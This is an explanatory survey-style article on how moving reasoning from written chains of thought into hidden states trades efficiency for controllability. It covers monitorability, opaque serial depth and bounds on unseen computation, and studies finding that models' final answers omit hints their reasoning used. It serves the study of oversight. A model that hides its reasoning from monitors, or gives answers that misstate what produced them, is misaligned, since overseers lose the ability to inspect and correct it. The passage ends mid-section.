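# Efficiency and controllability in implicit reasoning: why internalised reasoning is harder to inspect and correct

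## Written and silent reasoning, and the argument for a tradeoff

Implicit reasoning is multi-step inference that a language model carries out internally, without writing down intermediate steps. In explicit reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes those steps out as text before it answers. Generating this text takes time and computing power, and since about 2023 researchers have trained models to do the same work silently. But written steps also let a person find a mistake, rewrite the faulty line and have the model continue from there. Silent reasoning leaves no such text, so several researchers argue that it saves time and computing power but gives people less control over how a model reasons and what it concludes.

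### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using that position and the ones before it. Each of these recomputed vectors is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the last position to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, then selects one. This process is called a forward pass, and it produces a single token. To produce another, the model adds the new token to the text and runs again.

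What each layer computes depends on the model's weights, or parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples.

The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence in one pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that, within a pass, information never moves from later layers back to earlier ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token on the next pass. The paper therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes the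 same point by counting passes. Writing T tokens takes the input through T passes in sequence, whereas a model that answers at once gets a single pass.

Models also store facts in their weights. Given the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", a model can supply the name Lula without consulting a document. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied a harder prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". This is a multi-hop question because it requires two facts, who sang the song and who that person's mother is. Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity. If $r_1$ maps a song to its singer and $r_2$ maps a person to their mother, the answer is $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, where $e_1$ is the song and $r_1(e_1)$ is the bridge entity. A written chain of thought would normally name him, whereas in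 silent reasoning any recall of him happens in the hidden states.

A correct silent answer does not prove that the model made both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first hop finds the year, 1984, and the second finds the host, the United States. But a model that has often seen her name near "United States" in its training text can give the right answer without finding the year. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to such shortcuts. A model that answers by association may have no intermediate year for anyone to correct.

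### One notation for both kinds of reasoning

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe reasoning of either kind as two draws from the same model. Given an input $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ first produces a trace $z$ of $M$ intermediate steps, and then an answer $a$:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M}).$$

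Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over what may follow $x$, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". In explicit reasoning, the trace is text that the model outputs with the answer $a$. In implicit reasoning, the trace is a sequence of hidden states or similar internal vectors, and the model outputs only $a$.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), an early work on training models to reason implicitly, uses 12 × 3 as an example. An explicit model writes the trace of partial products, 6 + 30, and then the answer, 36. An implicit model learns from the partial products during training but prints only 36 in use. If the training succeeded, it works out the partial products internally. The paper distinguishes both from a model trained only on questions and answers. That model also prints only 36, so a user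 who sees only the output cannot tell it from the implicit model.

A written trace is easier to correct than a hidden one, even though the formula is the same for both. The second draw conditions on whatever trace it receives. If the trace is text, a person can replace a mistaken 6 + 20 with 6 + 30 and draw the answer again. The formula also allows a person to swap in a different hidden state, but they would have to know which vector stands for 30. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latent Space*, a survey of computation in hidden states, that the individual dimensions of these vectors do not correspond straightforwardly to features a person would recognise.

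### Two ways of taking the steps out of the text

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar (2026) asks whether a model's parameters can absorb the computation that its written steps express. People who discuss moving reasoning into parameters tend to conflate two quite different kinds of training.

One of them trains a model to need no intermediate steps at all. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, define internalisation as a change to a network's weights after which it implements, in far fewer steps, a procedure that used to take it many. Suppose that one pass over a text of $n$ tokens takes time $r(n)$. Writing out $T$ tokens then takes at least

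$$r(n) + r(n+1) + \dots + r(n+T-1),$$

while a fully internalised model takes $r(n)$. Their formal definition also requires the new weights to give the same answer as the old procedure on every possible input, which is a stricter standard than training usually meets. A common way to approach it is to delete the written steps from the training examples a few at a time.

The other kind of training keeps a sequence of steps but replaces one or more written steps with a latent step, in which the model feeds its final hidden state straight back in as the next input without producing a token. Coconut and CODI are well-known systems of this type. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), one such vector can carry more information than one token, so a model often needs far fewer latent steps than it would need written tokens. This training changes the weights too, since the model has to learn to use its own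 vectors as input. But the reasoning in each run is held in a sequence of vectors specific to that run, which somebody could in principle inspect or replace one by one. A model that answers in a single pass has no such sequence, and its intermediate results, if it has any, are somewhere in its layers.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a way to measure how much reasoning can go on out of sight. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that a person can interpret. In an ordinary Transformer every token counts as such a point. With $L$ layers, $T$ tokens of text and vectors of $D$ numbers, the depth is then at most of the order of

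$$L(\log T + \log D).$$

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations at the longest text the model accepts. If the model instead takes $K$ latent steps that nobody can interpret, the expression becomes

$$K \cdot L(\log T + \log D),$$

so ten latent steps allow roughly ten times as long an unseen computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopt the assumption that latent steps are uninterpretable for the sake of the calculation and leave open whether it is true. By the same measure, a model that has learned to skip its steps stays at the single-pass figure, and everything it does has to fit within that.

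Silent reasoning can occur without either kind of training. Ordinary models answer some two-hop questions silently without being deliberately trained to, and much of the research on editing stored facts concerns such models.

### What it takes to control a line of reasoning

Suppose that a model, asked for 12 × 3, writes 6 + 20 and then 26. Correcting it takes five operations. Somebody has to *read* the steps, which here means seeing the 6 and the 20. They have to *locate* the fault in the 20, and *change* it to 30. The change then has to *carry through*, so that the model uses the 30 and arrives at 36. And the correction has to be one that people can *contain*: the 6 should stay as it was, and so should the model's answers to problems it already gets right. Controllability is people's ability to do all five. (The phrase "chain-of-thought controllability" in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle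 to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* means something different, a model's own ability to control what it writes there.)

People can attempt such a correction in three ways. During a run, a person or a monitoring program can interrupt the model, alter a step and let it continue. After an answer, someone can edit the finished reasoning and ask for a new answer. Both of these corrections affect only one run. The third kind is a lasting correction, which changes the model's behaviour for everyone who uses it from then on. Knowledge editing aims at this, and *CRANE* (2026) defines it as updating specific facts in a deployed model while preserving unrelated knowledge. A lasting correction takes more work to contain than one made during a run, because everything else the model knows has to be protected.

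The fourth operation can fail even when the user has read the reasoning and located the error. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a familiar failure in which a user points out the faulty step, the model agrees that it made a mistake, and then it makes the same mistake again. The paper proposes a system for correcting the reasoning after the model has answered. The user edits the written chain directly, and software compares the new version with the old, highlights the edit, removes most of what came after it and sends the revised reasoning back to the model with the question. In preliminary tests, the model could still regenerate its old, wrong continuation when the revised input stayed too close to the original. The system therefore masks the numbers in the surrounding steps and has a second model rewrite the edited chain before the first one sees it.

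### The argument in five premises

The case for a tradeoff runs as follows.

1. Silent reasoning is cheaper, because the model goes through fewer passes before it answers.
2. People can read written reasoning and change it, and when they change a step, the answer changes accordingly.
3. Hidden states give people no equal means of reading, locating and changing a step.
4. Editing the weights does not make up for this, because a fact corrected there often fails to reach the conclusions that depend on it.
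5. Counterfactual premises suffer too. When a question asks the model to suppose something that contradicts what it has stored, silent reasoning tends to fall back on the stored fact.

If all five hold, a developer who internalises a model's reasoning to save on inference loses some control over that reasoning and has no tool available to restore it.

Li and colleagues state the central loss, described in premise 3, most directly. They write that explicit prompting lets people steer and check the steps, whereas implicit reasoning has "no built-in mechanisms" for guiding, inspecting or correcting the hidden process. When a hidden computation goes wrong, there is often no intermediate signal or uncertainty estimate to warn anyone. A model prompted to reason implicitly can also skip or merge steps. They separately list the related problem that an observer who sees no steps cannot tell whether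 the model reasoned at all or drew on memorised knowledge and chance correlations. Li and colleagues do not rule out adding the mechanisms that are not built in, and they name some candidates, including computation that can run in reverse and hybrid schemes in which people steer internal states or verify the transitions between them.

Others have made the same complaint about latent steps in particular. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) calls such reasoning hard to inspect, verify or correct in settings where reliability is critical. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) accepts that latent reasoning models promise efficiency but objects that they remove the visible chain, the main thing people rely on to oversee a model. Deng and colleagues, arguing in favour of implicit reasoning, had already acknowledged in 2023 that the methods a model develops internally might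 be more efficient but less interpretable to humans.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. Kalwar writes that intermediate traces dominate the latency, memory use and serving cost of reasoning models, and Deng and colleagues put the written working for a single five-digit multiplication at about seventy tokens. Premise 2 is easier to doubt. Kalwar, an advocate of internalisation, states that whether the final answer is correct has no causal relation to whether the trace is correct. If that were true in general, editing a written step would correct the text without reliably correcting the answer, and silent reasoning would take away little control. Premise 3 is a comparison. It holds even if people can read something from hidden states or alter them with some effect, and fails only if they can do so about as well as with text.

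Premise 4 depends on how a model stores what it knows. Yang and colleagues reason that if a model recalls a complex fact as a separate item instead of inferring it from simpler ones, editing the simpler facts will never be enough. Changing the singer of "Superstition" in such a model would not change its answer about the singer's mother. They also reason that a model that silently composes its facts would need to store each fact only once, so strengthening that ability could make models more controllable. On this view, better silent reasoning would help with lasting corrections, even though it would make any single run harder to follow. Yang, Kassner and colleagues note that silent composition could reduce the computation needed for inference and make it more feasible to change a fact with a single edit, but that it is also less visible and harder to monitor.

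Premise 5 concerns suppositions that the model should adopt for one question only. Someone might ask, "Suppose that Michael Jackson had sung 'Superstition'. Who would the singer's mother be?" The model has to let the supposition override a stored fact without any change to its weights. In a written chain, it can write down the supposed singer and use that line in the next step. A model that answers silently has to hold the supposition in its hidden states, against the association it learned in training. If it answers "Lula", the user cannot see whether it ignored the supposition or lost it between the first hop and the second.

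## What silent reasoning saves and what it costs in accuracy

According to Premise 1, silent reasoning is more efficient because the model makes fewer passes before it answers. Timings support this, but the premise leaves out accuracy. Silent reasoning is as accurate as written reasoning on some tasks, but on others it loses nearly all the accuracy that written reasoning had added.

### Why written steps take time

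A model can read a question in one pass, because all the tokens are there at the start and the hardware can process them side by side. A chain of 100 written tokens takes 100 passes, one after another. In practice the model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, and each pass then handles only the newest token, in a roughly constant time $\tau$ if the text is short. With $T$ reasoning tokens and $A$ answer tokens, the wait is about

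$$t_{\text{read}} + \tau T + \tau A.$$

Full internalisation removes the middle term, while replacing the written steps with $K$ latent steps changes that term to $\tau' K$, where $\tau'$ is the time for one latent step. Like a written step, a latent step is a full pass through the layers, and it skips only the choice of a token at the end. So $\tau'$ cannot be much smaller than $\tau$, and most of the saving must come from taking fewer steps.

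Timings in *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough check. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, worked through school maths problems one at a time on a single graphics processor. It took 0.17 seconds per problem when it wrote an average of 25 reasoning tokens, 0.062 seconds when it used six latent steps between two marker tokens, and 0.035 seconds when it answered at once. Subtracting the time for an immediate answer leaves about 5.4 milliseconds per written token and between 3.4 and 4.5 milliseconds per latent step, depending on whether the two markers count as steps. If each latent step took as long as a written token, about 85% of the time saving would remain. The same calculation for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, also gives 85%.

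By these timings, GPT-2 could be at most 4.9 times as fast as it is with written reasoning, because even with no reasoning it still has to read the question and write the answer. Latent steps made it 2.7 times as fast. When the written chains were longer, averaging 62 tokens, the speedup rose to nearly six times. Current reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens for one answer, so they could save far more time than the models in these experiments, whose chains run from about 20 to 250 tokens.

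### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced stepwise internalisation, the standard method for removing all the written steps between question and answer. Its example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, for a total of 408. In the training examples, every number has its digits reversed because that makes the steps easier to predict, so the written steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer is 8 0 4.

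Training starts with a model that writes all six reasoning tokens. The researchers then delete the first token, the 8, from the examples and train the model to go straight from the question to 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer. Next they delete the 4, then the plus sign, and so on until nothing stands between question and answer. If $x$ is the question, $z_{1:M}$ are the $M$ reasoning tokens and $a$ is the answer, then at the stage where $s$ tokens are gone the training minimises

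$$-\log \pi_\theta(a, z_{s+1:M} \mid x).$$

This loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the remaining tokens. In the main experiments, the schedule deletes eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data).

Every deletion changes the loss abruptly, and this can wreck the training. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, uses running estimates from earlier gradients to decide how far to move each weight, and a deletion makes those estimates misleading. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser each time. They also use what they call removal smoothing, which deletes $o$ extra tokens at random, with

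$$P(o) \propto e^{-\lambda o}.$$

At their setting of $\lambda = 4$, $o$ is zero about 98% of the time. In the other 2%, the model practises a later stage before reaching it.

Both measures were necessary. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy without smoothing fell to zero after about 50 deletions and did not recover. Without the resets, it collapsed after around 100. Deleting 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight also failed, and deleting from the end of the chain largely failed. Deng and colleagues suspect that late tokens are harder to internalise because they depend on earlier ones and the model has only a few positions in which to compute them, whereas it can spread the work of the first tokens across the whole question. Even the full method is somewhat unreliable. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, only one solved the task.

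Internalised reasoning can be nearly as accurate as written reasoning and much faster. GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after internalising a chain of about 246 tokens. With the chain written out, it scored 100% but took 11 times as long. The same model trained only on questions and answers scored 0% on nine-digit numbers and 29% on four-digit numbers. The distillation method that Deng, Prasad and colleagues proposed in 2023 reached 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit numbers.

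So losing accuracy is not inevitable. But this task is narrow, and the model was trained on 808,000 problems, all with numbers of the same length and all solved by the same procedure. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small could no longer internalise the whole chain.

Results were less favourable on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems in which both the wording and the steps vary. The table shows the accuracy that Deng and colleagues report. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of written reasoning's advantage over answer-only training that remains after internalisation.

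| Model | Written steps | Internalised | Trained on answers only | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% | 43% |

Mistral 7B, the largest of the four, loses 17 points, and Phi-3 gains almost nothing from its internalised training. The chains on these problems are also much shorter, at about 24 tokens, so internalising them saves less time, even though it lowers accuracy more.

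### Coconut and CODI

Full internalisation leaves the model a single pass for all its reasoning. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) designed Coconut, described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, to restore some of the lost passes. A marker token after the question switches the model to latent mode. The model takes a fixed number of latent steps, then a second marker returns it to ordinary text and it writes the answer.

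Coconut's training borrows the gradual schedule of stepwise internalisation. At stage $k$, the researchers replace the first $k$ written steps with latent ones, using $c$ latent steps for each. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at that stage as

$$-\log p_\theta(S^{(k+1 \dots M)} \mid h_k, x),$$

where $S^{(k+1 \dots M)}$ are the written steps that remain and $h_k$ is the latent state that stands in for the deleted ones. Nothing in this loss scores $h_k$ itself. As Hao and colleagues point out, the training does not push the model to compress the deleted text, only to produce vectors that help it predict what follows.

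CODI runs in much the same way, with six latent steps, but Shen and colleagues train it without a gradual schedule. They believe that a model trained in stages tends to forget, and that an error at one stage carries over into the next. In CODI a single model learns two tasks at once. As teacher, it writes out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it gets the same question, takes its latent steps and gives the answer. The training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the teacher's loss on its reasoning and answer, the student's loss on its answer, and the distance $D$ between their hidden states. If $t_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the teacher's and the student's hidden states at layer $\ell$, then

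$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} | t_\ell - s_\ell |.$$

The third term compares the student's and teacher's hidden states across all $L$ layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has processed the whole written chain, which has shifted its hidden state. The term moves the student's state towards the teacher's, which is held fixed.

Most of the benefit depends on this term. Without it, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K drops from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% it gets from answer-only training. Shen and colleagues also have to cut the last written step from the teacher's chain. If they leave it in, the teacher can copy the answer from that step, so its hidden state holds less of the reasoning and the student's accuracy falls to 31.7%.

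### Where latent reasoning keeps up

For mathematics, both groups trained their models on GSM8k-Aug, about 385,000 problems generated with the help of GPT-4, with the reasoning reduced to equations. Hao and colleagues also tested theirs on two sets of logic puzzles. In PrOntoQA, a model must chain rules together to prove or disprove a statement. In ProsQA, which they built, it must find a path through a network of such rules with many dead ends.

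The table gives accuracy, with the number of tokens or latent steps in brackets. Hao and colleagues include the answer in this count, whereas Shen and colleagues include only the reasoning and its two markers.

| Test and model | Written steps | Latent steps | Stepwise internalisation | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-2 (Coconut) | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) | 30.0% (2.2) | 16.5% (2.2) |
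| GSM8K, GPT-2 (CODI) | 44.1% (25.1) | 43.7% (8) | 30.1% (0) | 19.1% (0) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B (CODI) | 61.6% (25.4) | 55.6% (8) | 19.0% (0) | 30.9% (0) |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 (Coconut) | 98.8% (92.5) | 99.8% (9.0) | 99.8% (3.0) | 93.8% (3.0) |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 (Coconut) | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) | 98.2% (8.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |

With CODI, GPT-2 matches the accuracy of written reasoning on GSM8K and slightly exceeds it on three other sets of arithmetic problems that it was not trained on, for example by 42.9% to 41.8% on SVAMP. With the stronger Llama model, CODI is less accurate than written reasoning on all four. Stepwise internalisation does even worse on Llama, scoring below a model trained without any reasoning. Two base models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give little reason to expect methods that work on GPT-2 to work on larger models.

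Silent reasoning has its clearest advantage on ProsQA, where it scores nearly 20 points higher than written reasoning. One explanation is that writing a token commits the model to a single path. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, this commitment makes precise computation possible but risks an early mistake. A latent step doesn't require the model to choose one path. When Hao and colleagues made Coconut return to text after one latent step, it still gave several next moves a substantial probability, and the move it rated most likely was not always on the path it preferred after two latent steps.

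The table fits this explanation only in part. Stepwise internalisation, which uses no latent steps, scores 98.2% on ProsQA, and Coconut's schedule without the latent steps scores 95.5%. The gain therefore seems to come from the gradual training. Whether models use their latent steps at all is a separate dispute. ProsQA is also an odd test of how much accuracy is lost by reasoning silently, because written reasoning barely helps there, scoring 77.5% against 76.7% for answers alone. On GSM8K, where written reasoning helps a great deal, the latent steps do matter, and removing them from Coconut's schedule lowers accuracy from 34.1% to 21.6%.

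Written reasoning also has an advantage that a single accuracy figure does not capture. A model can write several different chains for the same problem and take the most common answer, which often improves accuracy. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that CODI cannot do this because it always produces the same latent steps for a given question.

### Why skipped steps are hard to learn

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, offer a theory of why silent reasoning loses much more accuracy on some tasks than on others. They study the parity problem, in which the input is a row of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of certain numbers in the row. The model has to learn from examples which numbers to multiply.

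Suppose the answer is $x_2 x_4 x_6 x_8$. A written solution multiplies $x_2$ by $x_4$, then $x_6$ by $x_8$, and then the two results. Each step depends on just two numbers, and the training examples show whether the model got it right. A model that has to give the answer without these steps must find all four numbers together. Finding only some of them doesn't help, because even three of the four predict the product no better than chance. Li and colleagues call this an interaction of order 4, and each written step an interaction of order 2.

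They then calculate how strongly the training data point the model to the right inputs. For an interaction of order $r$ in a context of $m$ positions, the useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to $m^{-r}$. The random noise from having only $n$ examples is of the order of $1/(m\sqrt{n})$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The signal stands out from the noise only if

$$m^{-r} \gg \frac{1}{m\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \gg m^{2(r-1)}.$$

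A step of order 2 needs on the order of $m^2$ examples, and a leap of order 4 needs on the order of $m^6$. In a context of $m = 100$ positions, the step needs roughly ten thousand examples and the leap roughly a trillion.

Not every skipped step raises the order in this way. A model can go from the Louvre to Europe without naming Paris or France, because the Louvre and Europe are themselves associated. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible. They measured how much information combinations of words give about the answer beyond what smaller combinations give. They found that simple associations dominate in commonsense questions, while GSM8K contains more combinations that can't be reduced to smaller ones. If they are right, silent reasoning works best on questions that need the least reasoning because a model can answer them mostly by association.

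The proof covers a simplified Transformer with one attention layer. A real model can compute an intermediate result in one layer and use it in a later one. GPT-2 Small's success at nine-digit multiplication also shows that gradual training can teach a model to skip steps it could not have skipped all at once. The theory is better read as describing what happens when a model has to internalise steps without guidance on their content.

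An experiment in the same paper supports that reading. On a 16-bit parity problem, ordinary implicit training took up to 314,000 steps as the researchers hid more of the reasoning. With ALiCoT, a method that adds a loss term tying the hidden vectors to the correct intermediate results, training never took more than 33,400 steps. The researchers also tested ALiCoT on logic puzzles of three to ten steps, written as short stories about invented people so that outside knowledge wouldn't help. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B model scored 95% with ALiCoT, 78% with hidden vectors that had no such guidance, and 100% with written reasoning. ALiCoT was 54 times as fast as written reasoning.

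That speedup is so large partly because ALiCoT's hidden positions start from learned vectors that are the same for every question, instead of from hidden states fed back into the model. The model can therefore presumably process them together with the question in a single pass. A variant that did feed a hidden state back was only about eight times as fast as written reasoning.

### The cost of training

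Developers have to complete this training before they save anything. In stepwise internalisation, deleting 246 tokens at eight per epoch takes 31 epochs, and a longer chain takes proportionally more. Coconut's training is slow because the model has to compute each latent step before it can start the next. An example with $n$ latent steps therefore needs $n+1$ passes in sequence, whereas a model learning from written reasoning already has every token and can process them all in one pass.

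Shen and colleagues report that training Llama 3.2 1B with CODI took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. The trained model saves 0.46 seconds per problem on the same type of hardware, so it must solve roughly 375,000 problems before the time saved equals the training time. This figure is somewhat too high, since a model that reasons in writing also needs fine-tuning. A popular product would reach that number quickly, but a specialised tool with few users might never reach it.

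Training these models still requires written reasoning. CODI and ALiCoT both need it as a target, and stepwise internalisation and Coconut start from it. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut directly on questions and answers, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model with no latent steps. The developer therefore has to pay for the written chains as well as the training. Once the model is in use, the developer has lower running costs and users have shorter waits.

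### What the largest models do in silence

The experiments so far used models of at most seven billion parameters. For the largest models, the best evidence comes from turning off their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on competition mathematics. The institute estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. With no written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

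Even with that caveat, the jump is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had estimated that silent ability on mathematics problems doubles about every nine months. At that rate, going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take more than two years. Redwood's projection assumed no large change in how developers build models.

Astra may involve such a change. Fortune (2026) reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped Transformer, in which the hidden states go through some layers more than once before the model produces a token. Each token takes more hidden computation, but the model may need fewer tokens or fewer parameters to reach the same answer. Fortune describes the result as considerably more efficient.

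Astra still differs considerably from Coconut, because it continues to write out a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence. If his figure is right, Hashim explains, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. It is also unclear whether looping explains the gain in mathematics. OpenAI found that Astra's silent ability rose together with its control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause the increase in control.

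Systems that do all their reasoning in hidden states remain small and experimental. BDH-CQ, a recent example from the company Pathway, has 150 million parameters. Piacente (2026), in *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos*, reports that it solved 29.5% of 400 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, with two attempts at each, for about $0.0007 per puzzle. Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy sposób „myślenia” AI. Model rozwiązuje problemy bez używania języka* puts this at about one eleventh of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but notes that the researchers calculated the two costs differently. BDH-CQ did well on some puzzles that involved rotating or moving shapes, and worse on colour changes and certain combinations of rules.

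OpenAI has no current plans to offer the setting that turns off Astra's written reasoning, so customers cannot get the full saving for now. They may still get part of it, because in OpenAI's monitoring tests at medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much shorter reasoning chains than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty.

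## When written reasoning can be corrected by editing it

Premise 2 is that people can correct an answer by correcting the written steps that lead to it. Experiments on recent models support this for many problems. In other cases, models ignored the edit, reversed it, or reached their answer in a way not described in the text.

### Why a written step is open to editing

The notation introduced earlier treated the written trace as a single draw. In fact the model generates it one step at a time, each from the question and the steps before it, so the probability of a whole chain $z_{1:M}$ and an answer $a$ is

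$$\pi_\theta(z_{1:M}, a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z_{1:M}) \prod_{k=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(z_k \mid x, z_{<k}),$$

where $z_{<k}$ stands for the steps before step $k$. A person can therefore step in at any point in the chain, replace $z_k$ with a corrected step $z'_k$, delete everything after it and have the model draw the rest:

$$(z'_{k+1}, \dots, z'_{M'}, a') \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{<k}, z'_k).$$

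The earlier steps stay as they were, but the formula does not guarantee that the edit will affect the answer. The model may give an answer almost the same probability after $z'_k$ as after $z_k$.

### One correction from start to finish

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, use a problem from GSM8K about a woman called Janet. Her ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? Suppose that a model writes:

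1. Janet uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs.
2. That leaves 16 − 6 = 10 eggs.
3. She earns 10 × $2 = $20.

A person reads the three lines and locates the fault in line 1. Lines 2 and 3 also contain wrong numbers, but only because they build on the 6. Zhou and colleagues found that flawed chains usually look like this. They start correctly, go wrong in the middle, and then carry the mistake forward, even if the later steps follow a sound plan.

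The person changes the 6 to a 7, deletes lines 2 and 3 and lets the model continue. If the correction carries through, the model writes 16 − 7 = 9 and then 9 × $2 = $18. The person then compares the two versions to check that the 10 and the 20 have changed but the price and the order of the operations have not. Since the model draws its words at random, one continuation may differ from the original by chance, so a careful check needs several.

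*Co-CoT* (2025) proposes letting users make such edits in conversation. The model numbers its steps and records which depend on which, so when a user replaces step 2, it recalculates steps 3 and 4.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often corrections succeed, using 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A correction succeeded if the model then got the targeted step right. Editing the chain of thought worked better than explaining the mistake in conversation, but more than a quarter of the edits still failed. In mathematics, 72% of corrections succeeded by editing and 55% by explaining. In biology, the weakest subject, the rates were 63% and 45%.

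In most of these tests, the "user" was a program with access to the reference solutions. Within four rounds, the program corrected 150 of the model's wrong answers to 200 hard problems and human students corrected 172, so the simulation probably doesn't exaggerate what people can do. The choice of comparison matters more, because the editing system was only 0.7 percentage points ahead of the best of three other correction methods after five rounds.

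Developers can also train a model on edits to make the correction last. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editing program looks for the first point where a chain of reasoning breaks an instruction, such as one to reason in Chinese. It replaces a short span there and lets the model continue, repeating this if necessary. Training then makes the replacement spans more probable while keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the text between them.

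Written reasoning can be corrected by editing it only if the text is legible, it describes the computation that matters, and the answer depends on the text.

### Whether people can read the text and find the fault

Many people who use the leading models cannot edit the models' reasoning at all. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, had to exclude proprietary frontier models from their experiments because the developers' interfaces do not let outsiders supply the start of a chain of thought. The developers can presumably still do so.

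Readers can learn less about a model's reasoning from its answer alone than from its reasoning trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave models hints about the answers to exam questions and searched their output for keywords that acknowledged the hint. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed them.

Even a complete and readable chain may give few clues that something is wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence out of five. The average rating was 4.87 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. A classifier given only the text scored 0.59 at telling correct chains from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given the hidden states scored 0.95.

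Finding the fault therefore takes knowledge of the subject or help from another model. Models have become better at this. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested models on five tasks that required naming the first wrong step in a chain. GPT-4 got between 17% and 62% right, depending on the task, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, got between 64% and 92%. o3 did worst on chains about sorting words, so a model can miss errors even in simple material.

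### Whether the text reports what produced the answer

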